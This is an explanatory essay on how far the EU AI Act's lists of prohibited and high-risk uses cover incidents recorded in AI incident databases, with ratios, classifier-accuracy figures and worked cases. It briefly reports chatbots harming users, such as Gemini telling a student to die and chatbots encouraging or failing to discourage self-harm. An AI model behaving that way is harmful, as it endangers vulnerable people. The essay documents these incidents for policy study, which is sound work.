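# How Well Lists of AI Risks Anticipated the AI Incidents That Happened

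## What are risk categories, regulatory triggers and AI incidents?

Any law on artificial intelligence must define which systems it covers. Lawmakers often list the uses of AI they consider risky, such as sorting job applicants, and put duties on the companies and authorities behind those uses. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Several organisations collect public reports of AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system allegedly caused or contributed to harm. Their databases now hold thousands of entries, so anyone can count how many of the recorded events a list of risks covers. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first yearly review of the Act's lists, draws on a staff analysis of incident databases and consultation responses.

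*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefits fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. The financial burden was severe, and many children ended up in foster care. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers this case in point 5(a), which includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them (*Annex III*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). No entry on the list fits an incident from November 2024, when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Risks Count?*). The education entries concern admission, grading, placement and the detection of cheating, and a general chatbot in an ordinary conversation does none of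 these.

These two cases are illustrations and don't prove anything about foresight. The Dutch scandal was already notorious when the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, while the Gemini reply came four months after the EU published the final text.

### Three kinds of trigger

A trigger is the condition that brings a system, a company or an event under a legal duty. Laws now in force use three kinds of trigger.

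A use-case list names purposes or sectors. The AI Act, for example, has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025. A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, or on a stand-in for this such as the amount of computation used to train it. The Act's *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). An impact trigger depends on harm that has occurred or is threatened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the one in California's SB 53, which requires the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its time) to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days.

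Each kind of trigger requires the authorities to know something different. To apply a use-case list, they need to know the system's purpose, which is a problem when a model has no particular purpose. They can apply a capability trigger without knowing the uses, but somebody has to measure the capability or trust a proxy for it. An impact trigger requires neither kind of knowledge, but it usually applies only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. Lawmakers also combine triggers. SB 53 binds only frontier developers, which it identifies by training computation, so the amount of harm matters only if the developer first meets this capability trigger.

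### The structure of the EU AI Act

The Act contains both a use-case list and a capability trigger. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service last updated in October 2026, states that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The Act sets four risk levels for systems.

At the top are the prohibited practices of Article 5. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview counts nine:

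- harmful manipulation and deception
- exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- prediction of whether an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of the internet or of CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and education
- biometric categorisation to deduce protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places
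- generation of non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material

Legislators added the ninth prohibition through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law, and it took effect on 2 December 2026. This affects any attempt at scoring, because whether Article 5 covers an incident can depend on when it happened. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database recorded the arrest of a man in Vero Beach, Florida, who had allegedly used "nudification" tools to make sexual images of a former neighbour. Had he lived in the EU, Article 5 would not have covered those tools until that December.

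Below the prohibitions come high-risk systems, which a provider may put on the market only if they meet strict requirements. The text at the European Commission's *Article 6* page gives two routes into this class. One runs through Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws. A system is high-risk if it is a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and if the product also has to pass an assessment by an outside body. AI in robot-assisted surgery is the Commission's example. The other route is Annex III, the use-case list proper, with eight areas:

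| Area of Annex III | Uses on the list |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification, sorting people by sensitive traits, emotion recognition |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
| Education and vocational training | Admission, grading, placement, detection of cheating |
| Employment, workers' management and access to self-employment | Recruitment, promotion and dismissal, allocation of tasks, monitoring of performance |
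| Essential private and public services and benefits | Public benefits, credit scores, pricing of life and health insurance, handling of emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Risk of becoming a victim, lie detection, reliability of evidence, risk of reoffending, profiling |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Lie detection, risk assessment of travellers, examination of applications, identification of people |
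| Administration of justice and democratic processes | Help for courts in researching and applying the law, influence on votes |

A system is on the list only if it matches one of the specific uses, so matching the left-hand column is not enough. One of the latest entries in the AI Incident Database concerns a Californian police officer who tracked a woman and her romantic partners with a licence-plate reader. The device is plainly law enforcement technology, but none of the uses listed under law enforcement describes plate reading. Some listed uses also have exceptions. For example, software that scores creditworthiness is on the list unless its purpose is to detect financial fraud.

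Article 6(3) also exempts a system that matches an entry from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for an assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself, documents it and registers the system. Systems that profile people are never exempt. The exemption makes incidents harder to classify from news reports, because the facts that determine whether it applies are in the provider's files.

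The next level carries transparency duties. According to the Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *EU AI Act timeline*, since 2 August 2026 people must be able to tell when they are dealing with a chatbot, providers must mark synthetic content, and deepfakes must be identifiable as such. Everything else counts as minimal or no risk, and the Act does not regulate it. The Commission expects most AI systems to pose limited or no risk.

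General-purpose models have a separate chapter, which has applied since August 2025. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such chapter; the Council and the Parliament added it during the negotiations. The heaviest duties fall on general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model can enter this class through the 10^25 presumption, or the Commission can designate it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. None of this depends on what a customer does with the model. The Gemini chatbot, for example, falls under the transparency duties, so users must know that it is a chatbot, and the model beneath it falls under the chapter on general-purpose models. Neither fact puts a conversation with a student on the high-risk list.

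The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in Annex I products to 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, therefore, no provider has to meet the high-risk duties.

### Three databases of incidents

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020 and is run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a report, usually a press article, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. Their short definition, given by McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, is "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system had some part. A near harm, also called a near miss, is an event that would have caused harm if circumstances had been slightly different. The database held more than 300 incidents in 2022 and more than 750 in 2024, and by 21 September 2026 its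 numbering had reached 1,697. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 additions between May and July 2026. Growth in entries doesn't exactly match growth in events, because editors also add older events. Incident 1690, added in September 2026, concerns the arrest of a Kansas police lieutenant in 2022.

AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, is an independent initiative founded by Charlie Pownall in 2019. It also takes submissions from the public and curates them by hand. Its definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, refers to "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and includes events that only potentially cause harm. The best guide to its size is a count by Allmendinger and colleagues, who merged duplicates and kept events from January 2016 to early September 2026. They counted 2,872 incidents in AIAAIC and the AI Incident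 Database combined, which implies that well over a thousand appear in AIAAIC alone.

The third collection is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Software collects news articles from a commercial feed, groups those about the same event, and labels each group as an incident, a hazard or something else, with a written justification. The monitor had counted about 17,048 incidents and hazards by mid-September 2026, and the OECD warns readers not to take the entries as its official view (OECD, 2025).

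That total needs careful handling because it includes doubtful entries, such as a company's study of AI agents that developed their own shorthand in a simulated environment. The OECD monitor also classed an anonymous, unverified report of job losses as an incident because, according to its machine-written note, the harm had been realised. Allmendinger and colleagues screened the monitor's records for actual harm and a real contribution by an AI system, and merged duplicates with the other two databases, which left 6,129 incidents. That is about a third of the monitor's headline total, though the monitor is still the largest of the three databases by a wide margin.

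All three depend heavily on what journalists choose to write about. Their entries also vary widely in scale. The AI Incident Database counts the Dutch benefits scandal, which harmed a great many families over years, as one entry, and it counts one hostile chatbot reply the same way. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge a tension between recording one umbrella event and recording each family's harm. A percentage of incidents is therefore a percentage of entries, and a poor guide to how many people suffered or how badly.

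The definitions differ on whether near harm counts as an incident. The AI Incident Database counts it, so it includes a report of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights (Incident 8). Under the OECD's definitions, the same event is a hazard, which is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, directly or indirectly, but has not done so. The AI Act also requires actual harm for a "serious incident", the kind that a provider must report.

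The AI Incident Database may exclude some events that the OECD's definition of an incident would include. McGregor and colleagues describe at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians, which the database's editors held back until someone could point to a known misidentification. The OECD's definition counts human rights violations as harm, so one could argue that the checkpoints were an incident from their first day of operation. Partly because of such cases, the editors proposed a second category, the "issue", for harm that has not yet occurred or been detected.

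### Three senses of "anticipate"

Saying that a list anticipated an incident can mean three things, and the evidence looks quite different for each.

Anticipating an incident can mean naming the harm in advance. The Gemini reply was anticipated in this sense, though not by the AI Act. Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with the risk sections of companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and found that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already disclosed a risk of that type to its investors. However, almost half of the valid matches in their study rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, and a sufficiently general sentence can match nearly any incident.

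It can also mean that somebody had a duty to test the system, document it or keep it off the market before the harm occurred. Alphabet's warning to investors created no such duty towards the student. By contrast, the chapter on general-purpose models puts obligations on a developer whether or not anyone has foreseen the particular harm its model later causes.

It can also mean that the event itself created a duty, typically to report it to an authority. Nobody needs to have foreseen the event if the law describes the harm broadly enough. A benefits scandal like the Dutch one would probably qualify under the AI Act, because breaches of fundamental-rights obligations count as serious incidents. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, this reporting duty starts for Annex III systems in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules. It would not cover Gemini's reply, because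 the chatbot is not a high-risk system, but models with systemic risk have a separate reporting procedure.

Strictly speaking, no incident recorded so far involved a duty that already applied under Annex III, because its rules are not yet in force. Any figure for the share of incidents that Annex III covers is therefore hypothetical. It is the share that would have involved a high-risk system if the rules had already applied.

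## How can an incident be matched to a category, and how reliable is the match?

To compute what share of incidents a list covers, someone must first decide where each incident belongs in the law. Under the AI Act, this takes six steps. The reader identifies the system and its intended purpose, then checks Article 5, Annex I, Annex III, the Article 6(3) exemption and the rules for general-purpose models. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a useful example because careful readers could disagree at several steps, even though point 5(a) of Annex III describes almost exactly this kind of decision.

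### From a news report to an article of law

The EU AI Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that not every automated decision-making system meets this definition. Matching an incident to a category also requires knowing the system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

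In the Dutch case, Paeth and colleagues note that it is unclear when algorithms became part of the process. One reader might count every false accusation as part of the AI incident, while another might leave out the early ones, which officials may have made without the algorithm. The tool's purpose is also debatable. A journalist would describe it as a way to catch fraudsters, while the authorities might have documented it as a way to choose which files officials should review.

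Several prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU AI Act depend on harm as well as purpose. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) gives the example of systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. The Act bans these only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, so the reader has to estimate a probability from press coverage. The ban relevant to the Dutch system is the one on social scoring, which covers systems that rate people by their behaviour or personal characteristics if the rating leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. The Dutch system arguably fits, because its discriminatory risk scores led to ruinous repayment demands. A reader who thinks so files the incident under prohibited practices and stops there, but one who sees a badly built eligibility tool goes on to the Act's other categories.

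**Annex I.** The Dutch software was not a product under EU safety law, nor a safety component of one, so nobody should disagree here.

Point 5(a) of Annex III includes systems for reclaiming benefits, which favours a match because the authorities reclaimed benefits from the families. Under the European Commission's draft, components that jointly have a material influence on an individual decision count as one system, and human involvement does not change a system's intended purpose. This leaves little room to object that the algorithm only flagged files and officials did the reclaiming.

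A system qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3) if it meets any one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work, improves the result of a finished human activity, or detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement. The law firm Freshfields gives sorting documents into predefined categories as an example of a narrow procedural task. The Dutch authorities might have claimed that their algorithm did preparatory work, but a risk score for individual parents is hard to describe as anything other than profiling, which rules out the exemption. Because providers make this assessment themselves, Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose methods of measuring risk that put their systems in a lower class.

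**General-purpose models.** The Dutch scandal did not involve a general-purpose model. When an incident does, separate duties apply to the system and to the model it is built on, as with Gemini. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that these duties can fall on different companies, for example when one firm builds an agent on another's model.

Under the Commission's draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude the high-risk uses. A chatbot such as Gemini could therefore be high-risk because of how its provider describes it, but its hostile reply to a student would still match no listed use. Whether the incident counts as covered then depends on whether the reader is classifying the system or the event.

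### A law about systems and a database of events

The Act requires providers to classify a system before they put it on the market, whereas incident databases record events that have already happened. The same translation tool could offend or mislead people in many separate incidents, and an incident can involve several systems. A system on the list can also cause harm that has little to do with why it was listed, for example if a recruitment tool leaks its applicants' personal data.

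Misuse is harder to match to Annex III, because Annex III classifies systems by their intended purpose and the Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose. A criminal who clones a voice to defraud a pensioner normally uses a product sold for a legitimate purpose. The AI Incident Database records such cases even when the software worked correctly, but they can fall outside Annex III even if they are foreseeable, common and serious.

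A user can sometimes change a system's risk class by giving it a new purpose. If a company ranks job applicants with a general chatbot that wasn't classed as high-risk, the company then counts as the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. A news story may report only that the firm "used AI" in hiring, so the reader has to guess whose system it was and what its documented purpose was.

Researchers usually avoid these problems by assigning each incident one of four risk levels: unacceptable, high, limited or minimal. This makes it possible to count incidents, but the levels do not cover the duties on general-purpose models. Researchers must also choose between high and limited risk, which the law does not require, since a high-risk system may also have transparency duties. Gasiola and colleagues do not treat limited risk as a separate level.

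### Coverage and yield

Once every incident has a label, two ratios describe how a list performed.

Coverage = recorded incidents that fall in at least one listed category ÷ all recorded incidents

Yield = listed categories with at least one recorded incident ÷ all listed categories

Coverage falls when harm occurs in areas the drafters did not list, and yield falls when they listed uses that led to no recorded harm. Low yield is harder to interpret, because a category without recorded incidents may mean that the drafters worried needlessly, that people took precautions, or that nobody reported the harm.

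Vaguer categories can raise both ratios. Suppose a law had a single entry, "AI that may harm people". The databases contain only harm, near harm and the occasional controversy, so coverage would be close to 100%. Yield would be exactly 100%, because the only category would have matching incidents. Widening an entry can add matching incidents but can't remove any, so it never lowers coverage. Merging ten narrow entries, six of which have matching incidents, into one broad entry raises yield from 60% to 100% without any gain in foresight. Results therefore depend on whether a researcher matches incidents to the eight areas of Annex III or to the specific uses within them. The Californian officer's licence-plate reader falls within one of the areas but matches none of the specific uses.

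Both ratios leave out listed systems that never hurt anyone. A better test would compare coverage with the share of all AI use that is on the list. To take invented numbers, if listed uses made up 5% of AI use and 30% of incidents, they would be six times as prone to incidents as the average use. If they made up 95% of both, they would be no more prone to incidents than average. The real numbers are mostly unavailable. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that for most types of harm, data on how widely people use the systems either do not exist or are not public.

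### How far readers and models agree

Thousands of incidents are too many for lawyers to read, so language models produced most of the published classifications. The best evidence on how well they classify incidents comes from *RiskNet*, a dataset built in Beijing by Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026). They filtered 683 million records, mostly news articles in English and Chinese, down to about 265,000 reports of concrete events involving AI risk. Software then grouped the reports by event into 54,386 clusters.

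A report could join a cluster only if the software matched it to every report already there. The rule was strict because a looser one had put more than 260,000 reports into one cluster in an early trial. But the strict rule splits some incidents into two or more clusters. It produced 476 clusters from a test set of 351 known incidents. If it split incidents at the same rate across the whole dataset, the 54,386 clusters would represent roughly 40,000 incidents.

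For 2,285 of the incidents, a language model proposed labels, including the AI Act risk level. Two experts then reviewed each incident independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the most that could be gained over chance:

κ = (p_observed − p_chance) ÷ (1 − p_chance)

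A kappa of 0.74 therefore means that the experts' agreement was about three quarters of the way from chance to perfect. That is respectable, but both experts started from the same machine-made suggestion, which probably raised their agreement. The figure also covers the whole labelling exercise, so agreement on the AI Act level alone may have been lower.

The models did much worse. Zhang and colleagues trained two models on 80% of the expert-checked incidents and tested them on the rest. The trained models assigned the correct AI Act level in 51% and 54% of cases. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of a level's incidents that a model finds with the share of its assignments to that level that are correct, were 0.39 and 0.40. Three models that received only written instructions scored between 50% and 53%. The two trained models were more than 92% accurate in classifying whether the harm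 arose before or after deployment, so they could evidently extract information from the reports. The difficulty seems specific to the legal label, which depends on facts that news articles leave out.

Zhang and colleagues then used the model with 54% accuracy to label every incident in the dataset. They advise readers to use the labels for aggregate analysis and not as legal judgements on single cases. This is reasonable advice, but an aggregate is reliable only if the errors roughly cancel, and we can't tell from the accuracy figure whether they do. The 54% figure probably understates how well the model would measure coverage, though, because mistaking limited risk for minimal risk doesn't change whether an incident is on the list.

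The MIT AI Risk Repository gives a more favorable assessment of the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which applies a language model to the AI Incident Database. Its website describes the tool's agreement with expert consensus as "comparable to the agreement between 2 independent human experts" and refers to a forthcoming article. So far, only a pilot has appeared, the Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

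In the pilot, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified ten incidents, first separately and then by consensus. Their separate ratings of the AI Act level had a weighted kappa of 0.56, which counts as moderate agreement on a measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Eight language models then rated the same incidents, and four scored below zero on the AI Act level, which is worse than chance. The team had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 study the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, the same model matched or exceeded the human baseline on every label.

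This supports the website's statement only weakly. The MIT team developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents it used to test them, so the final result partly measures how well the instructions fit those ten. With only ten cases, one changed rating moves the rate of exact agreement by ten percentage points. The team acknowledges both problems and plans a larger study with incidents held back for testing. In both RiskNet and the pilot, however, the AI Act level was the hardest label for models.

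Matching human experts can also be a low standard, because the experts may disagree with one another. *Unmitigated* (2026) used a model to find acknowledgements of AI risk in company documents. Its human coders agreed with one another at kappas between 0.43 and 0.72, while the model agreed with them at 0.64 to 0.88. *When AI Fails, What's Next* (2026) found the same pattern in labels for how organisations responded to incidents. Two annotators shared 66% of the labels that either had assigned, while the model shared 76% with one and 81% with the other. In the legal case, there isn't even an agreed set of correct answers to compare with, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority.

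### Correcting a measured share

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and their correction works here too. Let *p* be the true share of incidents that the list covers. Sensitivity is the share of covered incidents that the classifier marks as covered, and specificity is the share of uncovered incidents that it marks as uncovered. The measured share *m* then has two parts, the correct marks and the false ones:

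m = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives

p = (m + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The MIT tracker currently puts 31% of incidents in the Act's prohibited and high-risk levels. Nobody has published the sensitivity or specificity of the tracker's classifier for sorting incidents into these levels, so the error rates below are illustrative.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share if the measured share is 31% | Missed, per 1,000 incidents | Wrongly marked as covered, per 1,000 |
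|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 30% | 60 | 70 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 22% | 66 | 156 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 47% | 189 | 26 |

In the top row, the errors nearly cancel, so the measured share is almost exactly right even though 130 of every 1,000 labels are wrong. In the middle row, half of the incidents marked as covered are not covered. In the bottom row, the classifier makes few false matches but misses many covered incidents. All of these error rates are plausible for a task that models do poorly, so the true share could be anywhere from a fifth to nearly a half.

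Specificity matters most when the list covers a minority of incidents, because more uncovered incidents can then be misclassified. A classifier with a specificity of 0.69 would mark 31% of incidents as covered even if the list covered none. The formula becomes unstable as the sum of sensitivity and specificity approaches 1, where the classifier does no better than chance. It also assumes that error rates are the same for every kind of incident, which is doubtful because a model will presumably recognise a hiring algorithm more easily than an exempted one.

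The most valuable result the planned MIT study could publish on coverage is therefore a table of errors in deciding whether an incident is on the list, measured on a few hundred incidents that nobody used to tune the instructions. An overall agreement score is not a substitute for this table.

### What gets into the databases

Even perfect labels would describe only reported incidents. Mengesha and colleagues write that a raw count mixes together how likely people are to notice and report an event, how widely they use the systems, and how often use leads to harm. They add that databases built from news over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or diffuse harm.

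Their own case study shows how misleading incident counts can be. The team searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The two entries from 2024 each covered a single death, while the twelve from 2025 included broad reports, such as an OpenAI statement about the number of users who show signs of suicidal thoughts. Using software, the team estimated that the twelve entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm. From usage data, the team estimated that conversations in which chatbots responded this way numbered 2.4 million in the United States in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which users sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million over the same period.

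The estimates are rough because they rely heavily on OpenAI's figures, which the team extended to all chatbots. They suggest that harm rose by about two thirds while the number of entries rose sixfold, and that harm per conversation fell by almost half.

News selection probably lowers the measured coverage of Annex III. Many of its uses are administrative decisions about benefits, loans, jobs or visas, and a faulty system can turn people down for years before a journalist finds out, if one ever does. A deepfake of a politician, by contrast, can make the news the day it appears. The bias towards English-language news also matters for a European law, since newspapers in most EU countries don't publish in English. RiskNet corrects this only in part, because about two thirds of its event reports come from a commercial collection of negative Chinese news stories about AI, which is itself selective.

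### The hindsight problem

Point 5(a) describes the Dutch scandal well because the drafters already knew about it; the AI Incident Database dates it to 2018. The match is therefore not evidence that the list anticipated the scandal.

The obvious remedy is to count only incidents that happened after the drafters finished. The date a database added an incident is unsuitable for this, because editors also add old events, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a news report's publication date may reflect later coverage. The cut-off date is also a choice. The AI Incident Database held about 18% of its present entries by 2022 and about 44% by 2024, the year of the final text. Even the smaller group of old incidents can distort the result. If, hypothetically, 60% of them matched the list, an overall match rate of 31% would mean that only about 25% of the newer incidents matched.

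Amendments raise the same problem. Scoring the Act in its current form against the full record credits its original drafters with the 2026 ban on generating non-consensual intimate images, which they had left out.

Even a strict cut-off does not remove all hindsight. If another country's benefits office had wrongly accused families in 2025, the incident would count as anticipated, although anyone who remembered the Dutch case could have predicted it. A stricter test would count only kinds of harm that had no recorded precedent when the drafters wrote. It would measure foresight better but usefulness worse, because a law that stops a known harm from recurring is useful even if its drafters predicted nothing.

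## What share of recorded incidents falls inside the EU AI Act's listed categories?

About 31% of recorded incidents fall inside the Act's listed categories, according to the only published figures. These come from the MIT AI Incident Tracker website, where the MIT AI Risk Repository reports that 5% of incidents fall in the Act's prohibited class and 26% in its high-risk class. A single team produced the figures, and in its pilot the AI Act level was the hardest label for models to assign.

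### How the tracker arrives at 31%

Arcola AI, a company, runs the software, which calls a language model twice for each incident, according to Mylius (2025) in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. In the first call, the model summarises the press reports and assigns a type of risk and a cause. In the second, it rates the severity of each harm using only a structured list of the harms, because commentary in the original reports had led it to wrong ratings. The software also chooses one of the four AI Act levels, but not an entry in Annex III, so the published percentages can't show which listed uses matched any incidents.

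The website gives no date for the 5% and the 26%. The project's home page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, gives a total of 1,600 classified incidents. The tracker held 1,366 in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and 1,498 on 10 June, so the percentages probably describe the database around mid-2026.

An earlier version of the same page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, put 3% of incidents in the prohibited class and 35% in the high-risk class, or 38% in total. It also gave 426 incidents as 35% of the dataset, which implies about 1,200 incidents overall and roughly 425 in the high-risk class. The later share, 26% of 1,600, is roughly 415, but adding nearly 400 incidents cannot reduce the number in a class. Rounding could hide a small increase, but then almost none of the new incidents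 would have been high-risk. More likely, the team relabelled old incidents, as it did with the whole dataset in June 2025 (AI Incident Tracker (2025)). If so, part of the drop from 38% to 31% comes from the relabelling and is not evidence about the law or the incidents.

The numbers may change again, because the team plans to reclassify all the incidents with a newer model and clearer instructions. When models got the AI Act risk level wrong in the MIT AI Risk Repository's pilot, they rated it too low 57% of the time and too high 43% of the time. This is a weak reason to expect the share to rise, since some of those errors only confused limited with minimal risk.

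### What kinds of incidents are in the record

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, used the tracker's export of 10 June 2026 and give the count for each of its seven domains:

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
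| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

Most incidents in the largest domain are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, which made up 329 of 426 malicious incidents in the earlier version. The most common purpose of the systems involved is generating deepfake video. About half of all incidents were intentional.

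The mix of recorded incidents has changed quickly. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of fraud and scams rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share of incidents that people caused on purpose. The share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell over the same period, though the number of these failures could still have risen because the database grew so fast. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents. In a separate count reported by TechRound (2026), the news site Cybernews found 179 deepfake cases among the 346 incidents logged in 2025.

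These trends matter for coverage because most of Annex III concerns institutions that use AI to make decisions about people. It covers a system that wrongly rejects a loan applicant, but usually not the video generator behind a fake investment advert. Prohibited practices are a small exception. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline*, an older page, shows their share rising each year since 2022, to 4% in 2025.

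Atherton's roundup, which sorts the 148 entries added between May and July 2026 by theme rather than by law, allows a rough check. Only 13 entries (9%) belong to the two themes closest to most of Annex III, which are automated decisions by institutions and economic harms such as the scoring of job applicants. Adding the 18 incidents with robotaxis, robots and other physical systems, some of which could be high-risk as regulated products, raises the share to 21%. Adding the 25 political influence operations raises it to 38%, since Annex III lists systems intended to influence votes. The tracker's 26% for the high-risk class is within this range. A strict reading would exclude most of the political deepfakes, because people tend to make them with general video tools that aren't sold for that purpose.

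Editors' choices also affect the result. Of those 25 influence operations, 14 concern Kosovo, because Atherton decided to search local coverage of its election and then worked backwards through older reports. Those 14 make up almost a tenth of the quarter's entries.

### What RiskNet and other studies add

RiskNet, the much larger dataset from Beijing, has a different mix. Its most frequent types of risk are:

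| Type of risk | Share |
|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 19.8% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 18.2% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 11.8% |
| False or misleading information | 11.1% |
| Security vulnerabilities of AI systems and attacks on them | 9.1% |
| Loss of privacy | 5.9% |

In the earlier version of the MIT tracker, fraud and scams made up about 27% of incidents, more than twice RiskNet's share. Much of the difference probably comes from the sources, since most of RiskNet's reports are Chinese news stories. An incident in RiskNet can also have several types, and the model that assigned them reached an F1 score of only 0.58. If RiskNet is closer to the truth, the tracker overstates fraud's share of incidents, and therefore the share that Annex III could never have covered.

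RiskNet gives every incident an AI Act level, so it could in principle supply a second estimate of the Act's coverage. But Zhang and colleagues show the distribution of levels only in a chart without percentages, and the model that assigned the levels was right in only about half of test cases.

Very few other studies connect incidents to specific laws. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, assessed how useful the databases are to regulators, a question that comes before any count of coverage. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, come closest to such a count. They searched the reports behind 480 AI Incident Database entries for evidence that companies had followed Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act, a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In 77% of the incidents, they found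 no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires after a system goes on the market.

That figure does not measure coverage, because Article 72 binds only providers of high-risk systems and Mumtaz and colleagues appear to have applied it to all 480 incidents. The way they chose the sample is more informative. To study how the Act's duties might work in practice, they first had to remove 57% of the 1,123 incidents relevant to the governance of deployed systems. The removed incidents were malicious misuse, pure misinformation, scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and a few other cases.

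No comparable count seems to exist for Colorado or South Korea, whose AI laws also name areas of use. The evidence on how well such lists cover recorded harm therefore comes from one tool and one law.

### What applies to the other 69%

The tracker's website doesn't break down the 69% in its text, and a split into limited and minimal risk would be unreliable anyway. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a model sorted written descriptions of AI systems into the Act's four risk levels. It did well on prohibited and high-risk systems, with F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.85. It had more trouble separating limited from minimal risk, which the Act does not define clearly, and the choice of keywords could change how a system was classified. The descriptions stated each system's intended use, which news reports often don't, so the good scores are consistent with the poor results on real incidents.

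The transparency duties probably reach the largest part of the remainder, since about half of all incidents involve generators of images, voices or video. These duties do little against deliberate deception, because a fraudster who clones a voice won't disclose it, and the mark that the provider must put on synthetic content helps the victim only if a phone or platform detects it. All 1,498 incidents in the June export predate the duties.

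The rules for general-purpose models also cover some of the remaining incidents, but nobody has published a count of how many involved such a model. The 42 incidents in the human-computer interaction domain are a poor guide, because people also use chatbots for scams and chatbots produce false information, and those incidents fall under other domains.

Other laws apply to much of the rest. A voice-cloning scam is fraud regardless of the tool used, and the EU's Digital Services Act puts duties on platforms that carry illegal content. *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024) notes that even minimal-risk systems must comply with consumer protection law and the GDPR. Mumtaz and colleagues found that the GDPR applied to 219 of their 480 incidents, or 46%. That share is larger than the tracker's for the AI Act's two upper classes, but their sample contains no scams, so the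 two aren't directly comparable.

Some incidents probably fall under no binding rule. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the Act only encourages codes of conduct and voluntary compliance for systems below the high-risk level. One of Atherton's themes is fabricated quotations and citations. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for these under court rules, but a nonfiction book with invented quotations may not break any law. The number of such incidents is unknown, and it can't be found by subtracting the known shares from 69%, because one incident can fall under several laws.

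### Was the Act ever meant to stop criminals?

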